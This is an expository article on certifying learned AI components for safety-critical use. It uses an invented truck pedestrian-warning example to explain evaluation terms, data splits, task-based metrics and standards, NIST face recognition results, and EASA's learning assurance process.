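# Certifying the reliability of AI components across model families before open-world deployment

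## What is certified, and what counts as evidence

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of programming it by hand. Such components classify road signs for self-driving cars and look for runways in cockpit video. Where their errors can injure people, regulators and buyers want evidence that they are reliable before they are used. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that this evidence meets stated requirements for a stated use.

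How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) contrasts the developer of an autonomous vehicle, who needs robust guarantees, with someone deploying a classifier of pet pictures, who can rely on its benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, with a metric and rules for running them, that many developers share to compare results. The vehicle developer's task is even harder in an open world, a deployment setting where inputs can arrive that neither the declared conditions of use nor the test data covers.

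### An example: the truck that warns its driver

In an invented example, a manufacturer of industrial trucks wants a camera component that warns the driver when a person is in the truck's path. Three suppliers offer one.

Candidate A computes hand-designed features, such as the height and width of an outline, and applies written rules to them. It counts as a learned component because its engineers fitted the thresholds in those rules to recorded images. Candidate B is a neural network, a large formula with numerical weights that a training program adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Candidate C passes the output of a similar network to a knowledge-based module, a program that reasons from facts and rules that people wrote. For example, the module cancels a warning if the supposed person would have to be four metres tall.

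The candidates differ in model family, the kind of technique used to build a component. They share a task, the transformation a component must perform, which is defined by the form of its input and output, without reference to technique. Here, each component takes in camera images and outputs either a warning or nothing. The candidates also share a data type, the kind of input they process, which here is images. In a chapter for the OECD on evaluation campaigns run by the American and French measurement institutes, Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro treat the system under test as a black box and the task as independent of the algorithm and hardware. Some standards bodies organise their guidelines by task for this reason.

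The black-box view also determines where the component ends. C's checking module can remove a false warning, but it can also cancel a correct one, so an assessor has to test the network and the module together. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, point out that a good score for the object recognition used in parking does not make the vehicle safe, because the vehicle must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. Similarly, a certificate for the camera component covers only the warning, and the brakes, the driver and the layout of the warehouse need other evidence.

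The operating domain is the declared set of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the hypothetical truck, it might be lit indoor halls, dry floors, speeds up to 10 km/h and people who stand or walk. A truck will eventually encounter a worker lying on the floor to reach a dropped bolt, which is outside this domain.

The manufacturer's declarations also have legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's copy of *Article 3*, a system's "intended purpose" includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, ties a system's safety function to that purpose. The provider must intend the system to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and a system meant solely for user assistance does not qualify. The truck component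 assists a user in order to prevent collisions, so under the recital's wording it probably has a safety function.

### Evaluation, testing, verification and certification

Engineers, AI researchers and regulators use the terms "evaluation" and "testing" differently. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a future standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines evaluation, its broadest term, as determining by a documented method whether or how far something meets a documented set of criteria. It treats testing as one way to evaluate, in which someone measures a characteristic by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Xia and Zhu add that testing involves running the system, while evaluation can also be done without running it, for instance by reading design documents.

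Verification is evaluation that aims to establish that the product meets the specification its builders worked to. Validation concerns whether the product meets the needs of its intended use. Suppose the truck's specification calls for a warning when a person is eight metres away. Verification establishes whether the warning comes at eight metres, and validation concerns whether that distance leaves the driver of a loaded truck time to stop.

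In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, certification is a statement that a product has been shown to fulfil specified requirements, issued by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Before the body issues the statement, a reviewer considers the results of testing and other activities, and someone decides whether they demonstrate that the product fulfils the requirements. A statement issued by the manufacturer is called a "declaration". A refusal to certify can mean that the evidence fell short, even if no one has shown that the component is bad.

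The vocabulary is still unsettled. NIST asked for comments on the definitions of these terms when it published its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Aviation has its own usage, in which a single piece of software undergoes "qualification".

### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

Conventional software assurance rests on written requirements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the process for aircraft. Engineers break the aircraft's functions down into systems, and the systems into items of hardware or software. For each software item they write requirements and then code, and they trace the links between them in both directions, so that every requirement is implemented and every line of code is justified by a requirement. Tests against the requirements provide the rest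 of the evidence.

The difficulty of certifying a learned component starts with its requirements. Vidot and colleagues give the example of runway detection. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look across weather, lighting and sensor biases, so developers collect images, perhaps millions of them, and hope the data will cover what the written requirements leave out. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) raises the same difficulty with pedestrians, a category that rules can specify only in part and that examples must fill in. Yet ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes a complete specification of each component's safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept the training set as a substitute for one, because it may under-represent dangerous cases, which are often rare, and because the inputs met in operation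 may drift away from it over time.

The second break is between requirements and implementation. A trained network is a long arithmetic expression, and no engineer can point to the weights in candidate B that implement "warn if the person is carrying a box". Vidot and colleagues conclude that traceability can no longer show that the implementation is complete. They add that training can introduce unintended behaviour, for example through mislabelled data, and that the usual development activities cannot measure or prevent this behaviour.

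Of these two breaks, only the one in traceability differs among the three candidates. An assessor can follow A's rules line by line, but not why a fitted threshold came out at 1.7 rather than 1.5 (invented values). There is almost nothing to follow in B, and in C there is the checking module. The gap in the specification is the same for all three because it lies in the concept of a person in the path, so even perfect traceability in A would lead back to an incomplete description of what a person looks like.

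*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) cites an assessment that about 40% of the software safety methods in ISO 26262 do not apply to learned models. This implies that most of the methods do apply, at least in some form, so the conventional approach needs revising rather than replacing. The assessment comes from *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), which also proposes a revision. Developers know in advance that learned components will sometimes fail. Instead of disqualifying the components for this, the paper proposes, the standard should set different safety requirements depending on whether anyone can specify the function. This would divide components by task rather than by technique, and would put A, B and C in the same group. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* also makes a stricter recommendation, that machine learning be permitted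 only at the component level.

According to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), the main body of engineering standards still did not account for the statistical nature of learned components. Vidot and colleagues also see the gap in the standards rather than the law. European aviation regulation requires, roughly, that systems perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable conditions, and Vidot and colleagues see no need to change that requirement for components that stop learning before installation. Aviation regulators are working on their own guidance for AI. Whatever form it takes, certification has to rely more on measured behaviour and less on traceability than it used to. The measurements are usually presented in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

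### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their data into three parts, each defined in the AI Act. They use training data to fit the component's learnable parameters, such as B's weights or A's thresholds. They use validation data to tune what training does not set, such as the size of the network or when to stop training. Testing data provide an independent evaluation to confirm the expected performance before the product reaches the market.

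Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) warn in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that "validation" in machine learning means the development team's own frequent checks during training, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs. So when a supplier reports high "validation accuracy", the result comes from data that helped to shape the component.

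Some theory explains why held-out data matter so much. Let r be the component's error rate over all the inputs it could meet, and r̂ its error rate on the training sample. Nobody can compute r. Vidot and colleagues describe theorems, from what is known as "probably approximately correct" learning theory, that bound the distance between the two:

Pr( |r − r̂| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the training error lies within ε of the true error. The margin ε depends on the number of examples, on δ and on the complexity of the model. Complexity is hard to compare across model families, because a few fitted thresholds and a network with millions of weights are hard to put on one scale. Held-out test data avoid this problem. Once the developers have frozen the component, the margin on its test result depends on how many cases the testers drew and how they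 drew them, not on the component's internal structure.

That holds only as long as the test data stay independent. In the lifecycle that Ashmore and colleagues describe, a component that fails verification goes back for more data or more training. If the team then retests it ten times on the same images, it has begun to tune the component to them. A random split of the data can also break independence. Neighbouring frames of one warehouse video are nearly identical, so splitting them at random puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. Splitting by site or by recording is safer.

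Scoring also requires a reference label, the answer taken as correct for each test case. People usually supply it by looking at the image. Messina and colleagues note that human performance is then 100% by definition, because the organisers have removed the cases on which people were unsure. For the truck, those may well be the cases that matter, such as a figure half hidden behind a pallet in poor light. Testers can recover some of them by staging scenes in which they know where everyone stands, so the label does not depend on what an annotator can see.

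### The four outcomes of a yes-no decision

Once each case has a reference label, a component that either warns or stays silent can produce only four outcomes. The invented counts below describe a hypothetical test of 1,000 recorded approaches.

| | Person in the path | No person in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Component warns | Hit (190) | False alarm (24) |
| Component stays silent | Miss (10) | Correct rejection (776) |

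A miss can kill someone, while a false alarm causes a needless stop, and many false alarms may teach the driver to ignore the warning. The illustrative component misses 10 of the 200 people, or 5%, and raises a false alarm in 24 of the 800 empty approaches, or 3%. The same table works for A, B and C because it needs only the component's outputs and the reference labels.

### Metric, procedure and threshold

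The table doesn't show whether a miss rate of 5% is good, and people who argue about that are often arguing about different things. A metric is the quantity being measured, here misses divided by all approaches with a person in the path. A procedure specifies who measures it, when, and on which data. An acceptance threshold is the value that counts as good enough.

The measured miss rate can depend more on the test procedure than on the component. Suppose an approach lasts five seconds at 25 frames per second, and the component overlooks the person in the first 20 of the 125 frames and warns in the rest. The miss rate can correctly be reported as 16% of frames or, if the warning still comes early enough for the driver to stop, as zero% of approaches. A requirement of "a miss rate below 1%" therefore means little until the certifying body has specified the unit of counting, the latest useful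 moment for a warning, the sites, the share of difficult scenes and the software version under test. It should also specify who runs the test, since a supplier free to choose the scenes can meet almost any threshold.

The threshold comes from outside the test and depends on how severe the harm would be, how often people step into the vehicle's path, and what else protects them, such as the driver's own eyes or a speed limit. Messina and colleagues draw a similar division when they describe measurement science as identifying performance requirements, defining metrics for them, and building the test methods and datasets. Certification needs a metric, a procedure, and a threshold, because without a threshold the certifying body has no basis for deciding whether the laboratory's measurement is good enough.

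### A hard case for family-neutral metrics

A family-neutral metric, such as the miss rate, is computed only from inputs, outputs and outcomes, so it applies to any model family. The share of a network's internal units that a test set activates is not family-neutral, because candidate A has no such units.

Metrics that need a confidence score are harder to classify as neutral between model families. Suppose a component outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that a person is in the path, and an assessor compares those numbers with how often a person was really there. The metric is neutral in form because it uses nothing from inside the component. But candidate A may output only "warn" or "silent", which leaves the assessor with no score to compare. Counting a warning as 1 and silence as 0 would make the calculation possible, but it would treat each of A's errors as made with complete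 certainty, which A's builders never claimed. The builders could derive a score from how far a measurement lies beyond its fitted threshold, but that would change the component, and the changed version would need its own test.

Whether a metric should use scores depends on the task. If the truck only sounds a buzzer, the required output is a yes or a no, and B should gain no credit from a score-based metric. If the controller slows the truck at a score of 0.3 and stops it at 0.8 (invented values), the score is part of the required output, and A as built does not perform the task. A neural network that gave no score would fail for the same reason. A metric is therefore family-neutral relative to a stated form of output. For candidate C, the relevant score is the checking module's output, since the truck acts on that number.

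## Why guidelines can be organised by task and data type

An evaluation guideline sets out which tests an assessor should run on a component and how to report the results. Its editors could organise it by technique, with one chapter for neural networks, another for decision trees and another for knowledge-based systems, and each supplier would use the chapter on its own technique. Or they could organise it by task and data type, with one chapter on detecting objects in images and another on transcribing speech. The suppliers of candidates A, B and C for the hypothetical truck would then all use the same chapter.

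The argument for organising by task and data type has four premises:

1. A requirement concerns what a component does in use, not how its engineers built it.
2. The form of the output and the cost of errors decide which metrics are valid.
3. Buyers and certifiers can compare rival components only on a shared yardstick.
4. Tasks outlast techniques, and hybrid components fit no single family.

### Requirements concern behaviour in use

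If the buyer requires the truck component to warn early enough for the driver to stop, an assessor can check this by staging a scene and timing the warning. The check is the same whether the warning comes from fitted thresholds or network weights. Messina and colleagues likewise treat the system under test as a black box.

They apply the idea to decades of evaluation campaigns at NIST and its French counterpart, the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais. They sort the campaigns by the kind of input and the transformation the system performs on it. For example, they divide language processing into text and speech, and computer vision into single images and video. Technique appears only in a note on each entry, which records whether the systems were chains of separate modules or single trained models.

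The data type matters because the same task can be far harder on one kind of input than on another. In one NIST campaign, systems had to recognise the first report of a new event in a stream of news. Messina and colleagues put the success rate at about 85% for newswire text and about 35% for broadcast audio. An assessor who relied on the text results would greatly overestimate how well the systems handle audio.

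Some requirements concern how a component is built. A hospital may insist that a diagnostic program explain its reasoning, and aviation authorities have long expected engineers to trace code to requirements. Even when a requirement concerns only behaviour, the available evidence can depend on the technique. An engineer may be able to prove that a system of twelve rules has a property that nobody can prove for a network with a million weights. The first premise therefore supports organising requirements and tests by task, but it doesn't rule out requiring extra evidence for particular model families.

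### The output and the cost of errors decide the metric

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on this basis. *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (prEN 18281, 2026) approaches its subject "from the angle of tasks". It treats a task as abstract enough to leave out the details of each use case, but specific enough to show which methods suit the processing.

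For classification, testers can use precision, the share of a component's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of real cases it finds. Neither applies to inpainting, in which a program fills in a missing part of an image, because many fillings are acceptable. In object detection, a program locates each object, usually by drawing a box around it, and names it. Testers can use precision and recall for this task, but only after they decide what counts as a match between a predicted box and a real one.

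Suppose the hypothetical truck had to steer around people, so the component had to output a box around each person. A predicted box that covered only half of a worker would count as a hit under a lenient matching rule, but as both a miss and a false alarm under a strict one. A truck that only sounds a buzzer needs no such rule, even with the same camera and images.

A metric that doesn't fit the output can misjudge a system, as has happened in machine translation. Messina and colleagues report that systems in several campaigns had a success rate of about 35% under an automatic metric that accepted only one correct translation of each passage, and above 70% when people judged the translations. A sentence usually has several good translations, so the automatic metric counted many good ones as errors.

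The consequences of errors can change which metric is suitable, even when the output stays the same. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), which reports on NIST's face recognition tests, describes two uses of identification software, which searches a large database for the person in a photograph. A detective with one photograph of a suspect can look through fifty candidates, so the metric should measure whether the right person appears near the top of the list. A licensing office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day can't review them all, so it needs a threshold that keeps false matches rare, even though some true matches will fall below it.

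The choice greatly affects the result. With 12 million people in the database, one Microsoft algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the database returned a false match, the same algorithm missed 15.8% of the people it should have found. Both figures are correct, but the first would badly mislead the licensing office, and a buyer can't tell from the algorithm's construction which one they need.

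### How the draft standards divide the work

CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18281, relies on a companion document, CEN's *Taxonomy of AI tasks in computer vision* (2026, prEN 18288), to define the tasks. The taxonomy describes tasks from locating objects to stabilising video, with their inputs and outputs. An assessor would, for example, look up object detection in the taxonomy, then check prEN 18281 to see which of its roughly 40 metrics apply and how.

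ISO/IEC DIS 4213, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, covers tasks that occur with many data types, such as regression (predicting a number) and clustering (grouping similar cases). According to CEN-CENELEC, ISO/IEC 23282 covers evaluation methods for natural language processing in a similar way to CEN-CENELEC's own draft.

Organising the standards by task and data type saves the standards bodies from writing the same rules several times. For object classification, where a general metric applies to images unchanged, prEN 18281 refers the assessor to ISO/IEC 4213. For object detection, it keeps the general metric and adds rules for matching boxes. It gives a full specification only for tasks that have their own metrics. If the bodies had organised the standards by model family, each standard would have needed its own rules for matching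 boxes, and those rules could have become inconsistent.

The drafts can still change. CEN-CENELEC issued prEN 18281 in March 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment, and the taxonomy entered the same stage on 23 April. The taxonomy's catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 November 2027. In mid-2026 ISO also listed DIS 4213 at the enquiry stage, and the finished standard will replace a 2022 technical specification. The European drafts partly depend on this new edition, because prEN 18281 takes its definitions of accuracy, precision and recall from it.

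The arrangement may eventually have legal effect. CEN-CENELEC prepared prEN 18281 at the request of the European Commission. If the EU's Official Journal cites a standard of this kind, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The metrics in a task chapter would then influence what suppliers measure, whatever technique they use.

### Rival components need a shared yardstick

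If the truck's three suppliers each followed a guideline for their own model family, A's supplier might report that experts had reviewed all of its rules, B's that the tests had activated 90% of the network's internal units (an invented figure), and C's some of each. The manufacturer could not tell from these reports which component misses the fewest people. It needs results from the same scenes, with the same definition of a miss. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* explains that when such benchmarks keep the test conditions constant, evaluators can attribute differences in the results to the systems.

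Using the same scenes is not quite enough, because a component can reduce its misses by raising more false alarms. NIST's face recognition programme therefore sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that they all return false matches at the same chosen rate, then compares how many people each one misses. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, a trade press report on the September 2026 results, describes this method with a rate of 0.3%.

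A laboratory could do much the same for the truck. Candidate A outputs only "warn" or "silent", so the laboratory can't adjust it. But it can measure A's false alarm rate, set the thresholds of B and C to produce the same rate, and compare the misses. This would give the families a common measure without inventing a score for A.

A common measure is useful to a certifying body even when only one supplier applies. Two trucks with the same certificate should offer similar protection, and the body can't show that they do if it certified one by reviewing rules and the other by measuring a miss rate.

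Shared tests have weaknesses besides letting developers tune their components through repeated use. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* warns that test cases can leak into training data and that the results depend on the mix of cases. NIST reduces the risk of leaks by withholding its photographs from developers. A ranking also doesn't replace an acceptance threshold, because the best of three components may still miss too many people.

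### Tasks outlast techniques

NIST's face recognition tests are good evidence for the fourth premise because the dominant technique changed completely while the tests were running. Developers submit their algorithms as compiled programs, which NIST runs through a standard interface without seeing how they work. Since 2002 the programme has included searches for people who may not be in the database and has reported both missed matches and false matches.

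Between 2013 and 2018, face recognition developers replaced or supplemented their earlier methods with convolutional neural networks, a kind of network suited to images. In 2018 Grother and colleagues repeated a 2013 test exactly, searching police photographs of 1.6 million people. The table gives the lowest error rates they report and a more recent figure for a larger database, taken from Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest*, which covers results from 2026.

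| Test | 2013 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million people, right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | – |
| 1.6 million people, match missed with false matches held to 0.1% | 9.7% | 1.6% | – |
| 12 million people, match missed with false matches held to 0.1% | – | 10.7% | 1.11% |

The first row shows an eighteenfold improvement and the second a sixfold one, so the size of the improvement depends on the buyer's intended use. The improvement from 2018 to 2026 is less certain. Grother and colleagues describe their comparison with 2013 as an exact repeat, but Biometric Update does not say this of the later figure, so changes in the photographs could account for some of the fall.

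Progress was much slower before neural networks arrived. Between 2010 and 2013, the leading developer cut its misses by about 30%, and other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. NIST (2018) puts the share of failed searches at 5% in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. NIST could measure this drop because it kept the task and the error measures the same, instead of using one set of measures for older methods and another for neural networks.

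Because the algorithms were tested as closed systems, the tests could not show why they had improved. A later NIST report attributes the gains to neural networks, based on discussions with the developers. This limit of testing matters more to someone trying to improve an algorithm than to someone deciding whether to buy it.

A buyer would also have learned little about accuracy from knowing which technique a product used. NIST found that all the top performers in 2018 used convolutional networks and that the industry had adopted them wholesale. Yet error rates in a given scenario ranged from a few tenths of 1% to more than 50%. Some of the weakest entries may have used older methods, but with a spread that wide, knowing the model family is a poor substitute for measuring a product's error rate.

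The programme continues as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition* reports that NIST will close the identification test to submissions on 30 October 2026 and reopen it on 30 November. The new datasets will cover more kinds of camera, more variation in image quality and longer gaps between photographs of the same person. New entrants must first pass a test of verification, a different task in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. They may reject no more than 2.5% of true pairs while accepting no more than one in a million false ones. Roughly seven in ten algorithms with published results would pass. NIST has also set a limit of two seconds for processing each image on a specified processor, but none of its conditions specifies which technique the software must use.

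Machine translation also supports the premise, but less neatly. Messina and colleagues report that translation systems were long built as chains of modules, and that their performance stagnated or improved slowly. Developers then replaced the chain with a single neural network, which did the same task better and was simpler. However, NIST was concerned that nobody had shown that automatic scores predict how useful a translation will be, and it set up a separate programme to compare those scores with human judgements. A task can therefore outlast a technique even when its metrics need replacing.

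The history of translation also shows that some tasks depend on technique. Messina and colleagues distinguish high-level tasks, which people commonly perform and which require some intelligence, from the low-level tasks that engineers divide them into. When a single network replaces a chain of modules, nobody needs the intermediate results. In the truck example, candidate A extracts a person's outline as a separate step, but B may have no such step. A chapter on outline extraction would then, in effect, be a chapter on one model family. Editors can avoid this by defining tasks by the output that the larger system uses, which for the truck is the warning.

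Hybrids are hard to assess under any guideline organised by model family. Candidate C would need the chapters on neural networks and knowledge-based systems, and probably a third on how the two interact. The shift in face recognition must have produced similar cases, since some developers integrated networks into their earlier methods instead of replacing them. Under a guideline organised by task, the assessor tests the output of the whole component.

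### When a task label is too coarse

One objection to organising guidelines by task is that the same task can carry very different risks. The European taxonomy illustrates object detection with two examples, sorting fruit on a conveyor belt and finding obstacles so that a self-driving vehicle can avoid them. Missing a pear costs a few pence, but missing a pedestrian may kill someone, and a certificate for "object detection" would not distinguish between the two.

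The conditions of use can matter just as much. CEN gives the example of detecting pedestrians at speed on a rainy night, when motion blur and reflections make the task harder than in daylight. This kind of effect has been measured in face recognition. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) covers verification, so the task and data type stay the same. The best algorithms wrongly rejected 0.20% of true pairs when both photographs were police portraits. When one photograph came from a kiosk and the other from a border crossing, a single algorithm wrongly rejected 0.53%, and the other leaders rejected between 3.7% and 4%. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across* found that no algorithm led in all four applications it examined.

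prEN 18281 does not use a task label as a certificate, and the objection is right that a label can't serve as one. CEN-CENELEC expects the deployment context and the possible consequences of error to guide the selection, weighting and interpretation of metrics. The task chapter sets out how to count misses, but an assessor of the truck also needs test scenes from the declared operating domain and a threshold based on the danger to people. The fruit sorter can use the same counting rules with a much looser threshold.

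The objection is also no reason to organise guidelines by model family instead. That scheme would put a neural network that sorts fruit in the same chapter as one that detects pedestrians, although the consequences of their errors are just as different.

Writing a separate guideline for every use would make results harder to compare. Messina and colleagues assessed eight NIST and French campaigns by the same criteria that other researchers had applied to 36 benchmarks. The campaigns were closer to real life and often adapted to a particular sponsor's needs, while the benchmarks more often had automated scoring and exactly reproducible results. A guideline with general counting rules, but with scenes and thresholds specific to each use, keeps some of the advantages of both.

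### Models with no single task

General-purpose models are harder to cover in guidelines organised by task. A large language model accepts almost any request, and an agent built on one can choose its own steps and tools, so neither fits into a chapter on a single task.

For many safety-critical uses, an assessor can still test a general-purpose model on its stated task. Suppose a fourth supplier offers the truck manufacturer a general-purpose model that receives each camera image with the question "Is anyone in the path?" Certification concerns that use, whatever else the model can do, so the assessor can run it through the same recorded approaches as A, B and C. The taxonomy includes answering questions about images as a task. For systems that combine images and language, CEN-CENELEC expects evaluators to combine the methods for both.

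Researchers often test general-purpose models on lists of tasks too. Messina and colleagues describe BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models with 204 tasks, from mathematical problems to geography tests. Such a list can show where a model is strong or weak, but it can't cover everything users may ask.

The task-based approach stops working when nobody can state the use in advance. An agent whose declared purpose is "helping warehouse staff" has no fixed form of input or output, and an assessor can't say what would count as an error. For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act doesn't rely on a single task. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* points out that the Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring these models' capabilities and for identifying the systemic risks they pose.

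These other kinds of evaluation give a certifying body less to rely on. Red-teaming, a common method in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour, can find real faults, but finding none does not show that the system is safe. Methods that give formal guarantees require a deep understanding of the system, which engineers often lack for general-purpose models. A manufacturer that wants to use an agent in a safety-critical role would therefore do better to restrict it first to a fixed set of inputs and outputs, and then have that version tested as a task.

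### Measuring abilities instead of tasks

CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that its metrics measure performance at one point in time under defined test conditions, and don't on their own guarantee stable performance across all deployment contexts. The draft treats them as one input to a broader assessment of robustness, which is covered in another draft, prEN 18229-2. For the truck, a low miss rate within the operating domain doesn't establish what will happen with the worker on the floor.

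Some researchers hope to predict performance in new situations by measuring underlying abilities. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, a survey by John Burden, José Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues covering more than 125 papers, calls this the construct-oriented paradigm. An ordinary test might show that a component missed 5% of people, while an ability-oriented test is meant to estimate the trait behind that result, such as how well the component recognises partly hidden figures.

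One standard way to do this comes from the design of school examinations. The Rasch model gives each test case a difficulty d and each system an ability θ on the same scale, and relates them as follows:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

When ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. Suppose tests put candidate B's ability to recognise hidden figures at 4. It would succeed in about 95% of cases with difficulty 1 and 88% of cases with difficulty 2. If experts rated a worker lying behind a pallet at difficulty 2, they could predict 88% success without testing that scene.

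According to the survey, measurements of this kind can be robust to changes in the test set and can transfer more readily to real deployments. That would be valuable in an open world, where nobody can test every scene. But the approach requires detailed mathematical modelling and a good theory of what makes cases difficult. Existing theories mostly describe human minds, and a camera system may fail on a scene that people find easy. The survey's main examples concern the mathematical and cognitive abilities of language models, which are quite different from the abilities a truck's camera system needs. Only 15 of the surveyed papers belong to this paradigm, compared with 72 on benchmarking.

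Predictions are also harder to check for safety-critical uses, which need very high success rates. Under the formula, a success rate of 99.9% requires ability to exceed difficulty by about 6.9 points. Failures are so rare at that distance that the test data provide little evidence about the true curve, so the prediction depends mostly on the assumption that the formula still holds. If that assumption is wrong, the true failure rate could easily be one in a hundred rather than one in a thousand.

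Ability measurements are therefore more useful at present for choosing tests than for replacing them. If they suggest that candidate B is weak at recognising hidden figures, the laboratory can stage more scenes with people behind pallets and count the misses. Using ability measurements to predict success at a task would still require someone to define the task first.

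## What depends on the model family

A laboratory that tests the hypothetical truck's warning component as a black box can count hits, misses and false alarms, whatever technique the supplier used. Many people who certify aircraft systems doubt that such counts give enough assurance for safety-critical use. They also want to examine how the engineers built the component, and they would examine a neural network differently from a set of rules or a program trained by trial and error.

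### Why test results may not be enough

Safety requirements often concern very rare failures. Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturer can accept one miss in a million approaches with a person in the path. A test of 1,000 approaches can't distinguish a component that meets this requirement from one that misses ten times as often, because the test would probably record no misses in either case.

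A component can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If every worker in candidate B's training images wears a yellow vest, training may produce a network that detects vests rather than people. That network will do well where everyone wears a vest but miss a visitor without one. A tester will find this fault only by thinking to test with someone who isn't wearing a vest, but an assessor can see from the training images that everyone in them wears one.

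*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general reason to look at a component's history. Data largely determine what a learned component does, as instructions do for ordinary software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes the same view in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, writing that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated" from the data and learning process behind it.

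Even a black-box result depends on that history. The assessor can't tell from the component's outputs whether the developers kept the test images out of training, so the assessor has to check the supplier's records.

A miss rate also combines errors with different causes, which Delseny and colleagues divide into three types. Approximation error remains even with the best possible settings for the chosen kind of model. For example, if candidate A uses only the height and width of an outline, no threshold will let it tell a person from a coat stand of the same size. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample, and optimisation error because the training program may stop before it finds the best settings for those data. A miss rate of 5% doesn't show which type is responsible, and collecting more images mainly reduces estimation error, so a certifier needs to know the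 cause when a supplier promises to fix a failed component with more data.

### How EASA came to learning assurance

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* is a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations. It covers only components that use supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples, and that stop learning before they enter service. The engineers called this scope a reasonable first step towards certification. They named seven challenges within it: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability.

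A comparison of techniques shows why certifiers can't just insist on the kind of model that is easiest to check. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are easy to interpret, and engineers can prove some of their properties, but they perform poorly on complex problems. Neural networks have many parameters and need a lot of computation, but they work well on data such as images. If the task is to detect people in images, the component with the best evidence may therefore be the one that detects them least well.

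Guillaume Soudain of EASA, one of the white paper's reviewers, later wrote EASA's own guidance, published in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its non-binding Concept Paper. Its main idea is learning assurance, the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, handle new inputs, and remain robust.

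Engineers traditionally draw the path from requirements down to code and back up through tests as a V. EASA's version for machine learning has two dips, so it forms a W. In the first dip, developers prepare data and train and verify a model. In the second, they turn the model into something that runs on the aircraft's hardware, and verify it again. If the truck manufacturer applied the process to candidate B, it would have these steps:

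1. **Requirements.** The supplier records what the component must do and expresses the operating domain as parameters with ranges, such as brightness, blur and distance. It also sets requirements for the data, including their origin, their labelling and the independence of the test set. Experts review the parameters and ranges.
2. **Data management.** The supplier collects, labels and cleans the images, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. To check completeness, it can divide the operating domain into cells and count the images in each. Four light levels, five distances and three postures (invented numbers) would give 60 cells, and an empty cell would reveal a missing combination.
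3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the supplier chooses the model family, the learning algorithm, the metrics and their acceptable levels. It also confirms that the component will not continue to learn in use.
4. **Training.** The supplier fits the weights and keeps a record of how the errors fell. It shows that it can reproduce the training, and documents any later simplification of the network, such as the removal of some weights.
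5. **Verification of the learning process.** The supplier measures performance on the test set. It checks how much the trained model changes if the training data change slightly or if training starts from different random weights. It also tests the model with sensor noise, in adverse conditions such as fog, and on inputs from outside the domain.
6. **Implementation.** The supplier converts the model into a form that runs on the truck's computer. In aviation, existing rules for software and hardware cover much of this step, although EASA expects graphics processors to need guidance of their own.
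7. **Verification of the implemented model.** The supplier repeats the tests on the converted model and checks that the conversion has preserved its properties. It then connects the model to the sensors and the rest of the system.

EASA warns that the team may need a new test set if it has to go back for more data or training after step 5.

Much of this would apply to candidate A too, since its thresholds also come from recorded images. But the details depend on the technique. For example, A's supplier would also have to document how its program computes a height and a width from an image, a step that B may not have.

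EASA's objectives leave much to judgement. Counting images per cell works for brightness or distance, but EASA concedes that nobody can codify every background. Citing MLEAP, an EU research project, it says that assessors must judge completeness case by case, using several methods and much expert work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that how to meet the objectives remains an open question because EASA does not specify the tools and processes. Two suppliers could therefore satisfy the same objective with evidence of very different quality.

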